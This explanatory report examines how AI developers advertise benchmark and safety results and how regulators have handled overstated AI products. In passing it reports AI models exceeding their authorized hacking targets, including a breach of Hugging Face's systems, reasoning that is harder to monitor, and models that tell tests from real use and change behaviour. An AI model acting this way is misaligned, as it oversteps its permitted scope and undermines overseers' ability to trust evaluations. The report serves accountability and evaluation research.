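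## What do AI developers claim in public, and what has checking found?

AI developers can advertise what their models can do without official approval, which the European Union requires before a food company makes a new health claim. They run most of the tests themselves, choose which results to publish and post them on their websites on release day. Benchmark owners, testing firms, academics and journalists have checked some of these claims, usually after buyers had read them.

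On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where *aligned* roughly means doing what people intend. An advertising lawyer might call "most intelligent" puffery, since there is no agreed way to measure it. But many buyers would take the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, as a measure. A table in the announcement gave Astra 61.2 on this index, below the 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both models 53 points, apparently on a revised scale. Many of OpenAI's other claims for Astra were more specific, and outsiders could check some of them.

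### Capability: the settings behind a score

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, recorded both that score and a much lower one for the same model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes a task to the model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while another, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

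| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model | Standard | 7.8% |

OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent, with a footnote about Astra's settings. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, says that the two scores did not come from the same test and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a caveat.

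OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its settings. It said in the footnote that they match real-world use better and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and customers who use the model through OpenAI's own tools probably do get settings closer to these. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown five weeks earlier that the older model, Sol, also did far better with these settings, so the company knew this when it showed Sol's score without them. A comparison with the same settings would still have been impressive, since Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent on the standard harness.

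OpenAI disclosed below its tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem, and each published score came from the level that did best. A customer who uses one level for everything may not get all of these scores.

The scores also changed after publication. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Fortune reporter Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, stayed at 97.6 percent. Its main rival, Claude Fable 5.1, was listed at 87.8 percent in the first copy, 78 percent about three hours later and 83 percent the next day, and OpenAI's page later showed 87.8 percent again. Astra's lead doubled from about ten points to about twenty and then shrank back, although neither model had changed.

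OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and test run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also thought such changes were normal just before a launch. Some of the changes were unfavorable to OpenAI, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark, so the episode is weak evidence of deliberate inflation and better evidence that a gap of a few points means little. Chen wanted companies to state what they changed whenever they revise a score. Forlini had no such statement and needed an internet archive to find the changes.

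### Capability: choosing the best of many scores

The best-known dispute about selective reporting dates from spring 2025, and the models involved are now long out of date. Visitors to a website called Chatbot Arena type in a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses. Companies advertised their positions on its leaderboard.

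*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing the same.

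A company gains from this even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's measured rating, β̂ₖ, depends partly on luck, because only a limited number of people vote on it. If a company tests N versions and publishes only the highest rating, it reports

β̂_best = max(β̂₁, β̂₂, …, β̂_N)

which on average is higher than the rating of a single version chosen in advance. The maker of Prevagen had a similar advantage with its subgroups.

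Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the scores of the identical copies were consistent with each other. It also said the researchers had arbitrarily picked the spread behind their simulation, in which private testing could add 100 points. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new people voted. It added that any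 developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

LMArena was right about the simulation, but its point about the margin of error is a weak defense. A company that can choose among ratings will choose one near the top of the margin. If the 20 points are a conventional 95 percent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. New votes would remove this error over time, but a company advertises its rating on release day. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

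Private testing also has an honest use. If the versions really differ, the company learns which one people prefer, and customers benefit if it releases that one. Meta did not do so with Llama 4. It had entered a special version on the leaderboard, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in a January 2026 interview that "Results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

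### Capability: test questions in the training data

A model can also do well because its training data contained the test questions, or questions much like them. Developers with models on Chatbot Arena could see what visitors asked, and the largest companies saw the most. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure how much this data helped, they trained versions of one model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that the result might not carry over to the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge. The Arena data barely helped on other kinds of task, which suggests that the model mostly learned to please Arena voters.

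OpenAI has dropped a popular test, SWE-bench Verified, for this reason. The test asks models to fix real software bugs, and companies had reported scores on it at nearly every major release since August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

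In the opening paragraph of its Astra announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Because models might have seen the older weaknesses in training, OpenAI also built a version using only weaknesses from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, and Sol's score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. Some of the drop may be because the new tasks were harder. OpenAI published both results in a table, which showed that the perfect score came from the original version.

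Keeping test questions secret may not fully solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which secret tests brought most scores closer to user satisfaction but moved a few further from it.

### Reliability: what counts as a hallucination

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI reported scores of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". In the same month, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 51 percent for Astra and 92 percent for Sol.

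These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. OpenAI wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. Its benchmark therefore appears to count false statements a model makes about itself, such as offering to book a flight when it has no way to do so. Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 hard factual questions, and asks what a model does when it doesn't know the answer:

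hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions it declined)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its maker could also truthfully say that 25 percent of its answers were wrong, or that it gave a false answer to 20 percent of the questions.

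The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a model that knows very little can look excellent. A model that answers 10 questions correctly, gets one wrong and declines 89 has a hallucination rate of about 1 percent. In early September 2026, three developers could each have advertised first place on the same test. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 67 percent of questions correct, and Astra had the highest net score, 44, on an index that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones.

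The firm has good reason to count wrong answers separately. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it introduced the test that a benchmark that gives points for correct answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages developers to build models that always guess. The 51 percent figure does not mean that half of Astra's everyday answers are false, because the test questions are difficult and the rate excludes the questions it answered correctly.

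OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card for Astra had "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not include the number of test items. That number matters because OpenAI first published the rate as 4.2 percent, changed it to 2 percent a few hours later and then changed it back. The difference would be about two answers on a test with 100 items, but 220 on a test with 10,000, which would be much too large to blame on chance.

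Both tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra hallucinates less than Sol. A buyer who saw "4.2 percent" in an advertisement would probably think the model is right about 96 percent of the time, which neither test supports.

### Safety testing: what system cards assert

Some safety claims are vague. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Others are specific. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test modeled on the incident. It gave a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether the model went beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI reported that Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

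Six days after the launch, the company revised the alignment section of the system card. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it clarified how this test related to the model's training and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This was a proper correction, because a model might behave well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. But few customers read change logs, and the announcement still gave the figure as 0 percent.

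OpenAI did publish some results that a developer wanting only to reassure people would have left out. It said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers earlier models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each company tested whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and concluded that the danger was below some limit. Stein-Perlman mainly objects that the companies rarely explained how their results supported this conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI judged it not yet dangerous enough to need the strictest treatment. Google DeepMind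 published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

In these cases, the company gives readers a score and a verdict but no rule connecting them. No result could contradict the verdict, because the company had not said in advance which result would change it. Stein-Perlman points out that companies could easily fix this by writing down their reasoning.

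He also argues that the scores were too low. *Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance in a test, for example by giving it suitable tools, letting it try several times and correcting trivial formatting mistakes. If the tester does this badly, a dangerous model can appear harmless. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then allowed it several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a group of research tasks on which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic replied that the two scores were not directly comparable but, according to Stein-Perlman, did not explain why.

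He calls these examples cherry-picked, and all of them concern models that are now obsolete. Still, a company benefits from a high score in an announcement, so it has every reason to find the settings that produce one, whereas a high score in a test for dangerous abilities may mean delay and expensive safeguards. It is safest to assume that an announced score is near the top of the model's range and that a score on a dangerous-abilities test may be well below it.

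Developers' methods can also overstate a model's capabilities. In its biology tests for Astra, OpenAI counted every refusal as a success so that refusals would not make the model seem less capable than it was. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this adjustment probably produced the few large jumps over earlier models. A cautious method can therefore make it hard to tell whether a model has improved.

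According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard, STREAM, and recommends that developers disclose more where their reports lack detail.

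### Promises to the White House

Companies also make claims about what they will do. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults, to protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety.

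The companies' voluntary promises to the White House were too loosely worded to check directly, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each was taken word for word from the commitments, such as "Insider threat detection program" and "External red-teaming". The paper scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

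The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish what they did, and they have good reasons not to reveal how they guard against theft. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own. The result therefore reflects worse on the arrangement than on any one company. When the FTC doubts an advertiser's claim, it can demand to see the evidence in private. Nobody had that job for these commitments, so a company that kept its word could look the same as one that didn't.

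### What frontier safety frameworks commit companies to

Twelve developers have published frontier safety frameworks since a 2024 international summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

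Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped develop the risk management model behind the criteria. They judged what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Documents only a year or two old would be expected to fall short of nuclear standards, so the researchers added a comparison that does not depend on other industries. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had already published on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

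The low scores come partly from the wording. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps, including pausing development. All of them scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, because words like "severe" have no measurable meaning. Several judged their risk relative to what competitors were doing, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

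This wording makes a broken promise hard to detect. A company that promised to pause when risks become unacceptable can carry on and say that the risks were acceptable. Words such as "supports" gave supplement makers similar protection. The developers' best defense is that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, so a rigid promise may turn out to be a bad rule. That justifies revising a framework openly and giving reasons, but it hardly justifies leaving terms undefined.

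### Publishing enough to repeat a test

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims in AI are often the hardest to check. Academics who report a result on a standard image-recognition test usually publish their program and data so that others can rerun the test, while a developer that reports "no meaningful help with biological weapons" may publish only a paragraph. The paper lists what an outsider would need to check several kinds of claim and what is typically missing. To check the claim "our model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts", for example, an outsider would need the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but developers usually withhold the prompts.

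Developers have a serious reason for withholding some of this, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is itself useful to someone who wants to make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel instead. If even that is impossible, they could still report the result, but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release, because others could not check the claim.

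The paper is a proposal rather than a measurement, and its rule would cover only work that researchers submit to the conference, which excludes system cards. As an example of the problem, it uses Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK government's AI Security Institute did its own evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Even so, Anthropic had blacked out key parts of the risk report, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its safety conclusions.

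Repeating a test may also not be enough to verify a claim. The paper cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Two laboratories could therefore get the same reassuring result from the same test and both be wrong about how the model behaves with customers.

### What the "AI" label did to buyers' expectations

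Some sellers use the term AI for products that barely contain any. This is a form of *AI washing*, which means exaggerating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that it uses AI. The only AI feature of some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" is a button that opens a chatbot.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested what such a label does. They asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes and distances, 675 times each, with an ordinary office mouse. In one round the students knew it was ordinary. In another, the researchers told them that a machine learning system would smooth and speed up the pointer. In a third, the students also wore a sensor on the left hand that supposedly let the AI respond to their heart rate and perspiration. Both systems were fake, and the mouse was the same every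 time.

Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for both fake AI versions. Their actual performance, measured by combining speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, 5.57 with the supposed prediction system and 5.60 with the sensor. These differences could easily be chance. Afterwards, the students did not rate the AI versions as significantly less work or easier to use.

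The study was small, nearly all the participants came from technical subjects, and being wrong about a mouse does no harm. The students also heard about the AI from a researcher in a laboratory, and people probably believe a researcher more readily than an advertisement. But the effect on expectations was large, and none of the students suspected deception, even when the researchers asked about it at the end.

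In the interviews, most participants said they noticed some help from the AI, and some described the pointer as smoother or faster. Like Peruna's customers, they could not know how the same round would have gone without the label. One student suggested another explanation, saying "Maybe I was just more practised."

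## How have regulators treated overstated AI products?

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies that sold AI tools or used the term AI to sell something else. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The FTC's reasonable-basis rule already applied to AI products, so the agency did not need a new law.

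Three of the five cases involved get-rich-quick schemes. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to set up online stores, and said its AI tools would help them earn five-figure monthly incomes by the second year. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies". In these schemes, AI worked much like a patent medicine's secret formula, because it gave buyers a reason to expect unusual results and they could not examine it.

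The fourth case involved a more ordinary product claim. DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which would produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, or hired lawyers to check its work. The FTC could therefore challenge the claim without measuring how good the chatbot was. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence.

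### Products that did worse than advertised

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC, under new leadership, alleged that the tool's model worked well only on academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, which an FTC official compared to a coin toss.

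The comparison depends on what the testers counted. The FTC's notice *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes the 53 percent as accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text. If so, the detector missed 47 of every 100 AI-written texts, but the figure does not measure how often it labeled human writing as AI-generated. A detector that caught 53 percent of AI texts and never mislabeled human writing would be useful, though its maker still could not call it 98 percent accurate.

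The order requires Workado to have evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work. Timeliness matters because a test on last year's chatbots may not apply to this year's. Workado must also post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, whereas the general rule lets a seller keep its evidence private until the FTC asks for it.

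IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software for home security systems had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, had tested the company's algorithm and did not rank it among the best hundred, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.

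The claim about bias was harder to assess because people disagree about what bias means. The software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race, but equal error rates are only one possible definition of "unbiased". Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, did not want the agency to choose a definition. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) reasoned that IntelliVision could have defined "bias" but had not, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Equal error rates were one such interpretation, and the company could not show them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that calls a model "safe" or "aligned" without defining the word would need evidence for every meaning a reasonable buyer might give it, unless the word is vague enough to count as puffery.

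Evolv sold weapons scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 states. It said that AI let the scanners detect all weapons while students kept their bags on, and that the scanners cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If half of unarmed students set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 has to check about 500 students every morning, which removes most of the advantage over a metal detector. Evolv had advertised both thorough detection and fewer delays, but settings that caught more weapons also caused more delays.

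The FTC also accused Evolv of misrepresenting how its scanners had been tested. Evolv had advertised a report by a sports security center as validation from a "fully independent third party". This was an establishment claim, like Prevagen's "clinically shown". In a separate statement, Ferguson (2024) summarized the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. The settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its tests or their results. It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

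### A service that did not exist

In 2023 Cox Media Group began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. It told them that AI would find relevant conversations captured by people's phones and other smart devices, so that a roofer, for example, could advertise to people nearby who had been talking about a leak. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a significant markup.

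The companies also said that the people they listened to had opted in by accepting an app's terms of service. The FTC does not count that as consent to being recorded at home. It added that a service that really collected voice data this way would itself have been illegal.

The FTC (2026) made its orders final in August 2026. Cox must pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each to compensate customers. None of them admitted wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) explains that for twenty years the companies must keep both the evidence behind their claims and any test or study that contradicts them. An investigator could then find out what a company knew when it advertised.

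The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to ban the two smaller firms from selling surveillance products. The FTC (2026) replied that no surveillance had taken place, so its orders dealt only with the false statements.

### Why the FTC dropped the Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had an option for writing customer reviews. Subscribers typed a few words and got a detailed review, often with specifics they had not supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Such reviews would resemble the testimonials for Paine's Celery Compound from politicians who had never tasted it.

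The FTC alleged that Rytr's service gave other people the *means and instrumentalities* to deceive, and that offering it was unfair in itself. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. The commissioners approved the case three to two, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak opposed, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the service.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC canceled the Rytr order. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes that a supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr had supplied no marketing material, and its tool had an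 honest use, because a real customer could edit the draft into a true review. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud, or even that anyone had published the reviews. For its unfairness claim, the FTC had also not shown substantial harm or weighed that harm against the benefits.

Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and typewriters. The comparison is too generous to Rytr, which, unlike a pencil, can make up details about a meal the writer never ate. But the original case did have a serious gap, because the FTC needed evidence that customers had posted fake reviews and didn't have it. It might have found some if it had looked further.

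DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can be used for but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. The agency also still holds suppliers liable in clearer cases. It charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox misleading sales material, a ground for liability recognized in the Rytr order.

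The approach is therefore weakest when a harmful product matches its advertising. Similarly, the radium drink Radithor was legal because its label was accurate.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. DiResta explains that a wrong answer from an AI system would not by itself break the law, but a company could be liable for misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC also warns developers in the statement against altering their models' answers to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states.

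### Texas and the "severe hallucination rate"

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over its claims about how often its AI made mistakes. The company sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals.

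Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate. For five years, if it advertises such a measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings.

The state did not publish its own error rate, so outsiders still don't know how often the software made serious mistakes. To judge the claimed rate, a hospital would need to know which errors counted as severe, who decided, and how many summaries they checked, since establishing a rate that low takes a very large sample. The settlement would give a hospital the definition and the method, but not necessarily proof. Workado's order goes further by requiring evidence for the claim as well as a public description of that evidence.

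### The advertising industry's own forum

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews national advertising and recommends changes. Companies don't have to comply, but if they refuse, NAD can refer them to the FTC. NAD started its 2025 AI cases itself instead of waiting for a competitor to complain, according to the National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026).

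In 2025 NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in advertising for Apple Intelligence, because some of the features were not yet available. It also examined Microsoft's claims that its Copilot assistant made people more productive. The claims relied on a survey of users who felt more productive, much as the students with the fake AI mouse had felt helped. NAD considered the survey poor evidence of how much work the users had actually done.

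In December 2025 NAD reviewed a baby monitor that its seller advertised as "AI-Powered" and able to detect crying and laughing. NAD accepted the "AI-Powered" label because the monitor contained an AI chip. But the company's own tests showed about 78 percent accuracy for crying and 89 percent for laughing, and the feature worked only at certain distances with the baby in the picture. Because parents could take the advertising as a promise of safety, NAD recommended that the company disclose these limits prominently.

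### Lawsuits by customers and competitors

Customers also sued Apple over the AI features it had advertised too early. Apple agreed in May 2026 to a proposed $250 million settlement, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026). The settlement covers about 37 million devices, so buyers would get less than $7 a device if they all filed claims. The advertised payments of $25 to $95 are possible only if most don't. Apple settled before trial, so no court decided whether its advertising was deceptive.

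A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, and ask a judge to stop an advertising campaign before trial. If a company calls a product AI-powered and it contains no AI, the competitor does not need a survey to show that buyers were deceived. Competitors are well placed to notice false claims, though they are unlikely to challenge exaggerations they also make.

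### Claims to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, treats some AI washing as a fraud on investors. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had said it used clients' data and AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but the SEC found that the firm lacked the AI abilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The SEC's rules already require advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate any material fact they advertise if the agency asks.

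In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people were still helping with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition. Investors have also brought several lawsuits in 2026 over exaggerated AI claims, according to Fleischaker (2026), *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*.

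### How much the cases have achieved

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases about AI washing between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC can protect businesses as buyers, and a small shop owner is hardly better able than a household to check whether an advertising service really listens to conversations.

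Most of the companies were small, and the FTC recovered little money from some of them. DiResta reports an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business opportunities built around conversational AI. According to CFO Dive, the company has to pay only $50,000 because it could not afford the rest.

| Case | Sum in the order | What the company had to pay or do |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI | $18 million | Pay $50,000 and stop selling business opportunities |
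| FBA Machine, an online storefront scheme | $15.7 million | Pay part of the sum and stop selling business opportunities |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | $930,000 | Pay in full |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | Pay in full and notify subscribers |
| Evolv | None | Let some schools cancel their contracts |
| Workado | None | Notify customers and post its evidence |

The FTC has limited power to demand more. Since the *AMG* decision, refunds for deceptive advertising have been slow to get. Ferguson thought that even letting schools cancel their contracts with Evolv was at the edge of the agency's authority. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out an FTC administrative order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and questioned the agency's use of its own proceedings in deceptive advertising cases. Settlements avoid this problem because the company agrees to the order, but they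 leave open how much evidence a court would require for a claim about AI.

None of the thirteen cases was against a company that trains the most advanced models, although the FTC now has an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The claims were also fairly easy to check. An outside tester could run Workado's detector on sample texts, and a federal laboratory had already ranked IntelliVision's algorithm. But testing Evolv's scanners could not have revealed that the company had helped edit the report on them. To challenge a claim about such a report, a regulator needs to know what happened between the company and its testers.

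## Can developers be held to what they say about safety?

A developer's statements about its safety work are harder to check than most of the claims in the FTC's AI cases, because the company holds the evidence. In 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at such statements, and New York and Illinois followed. In 2026, state attorneys general and campaign groups sued the largest developers, and the FTC began investigating two of them. No court appears to have decided any of these disputes yet.

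### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as *large frontier developers* and must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

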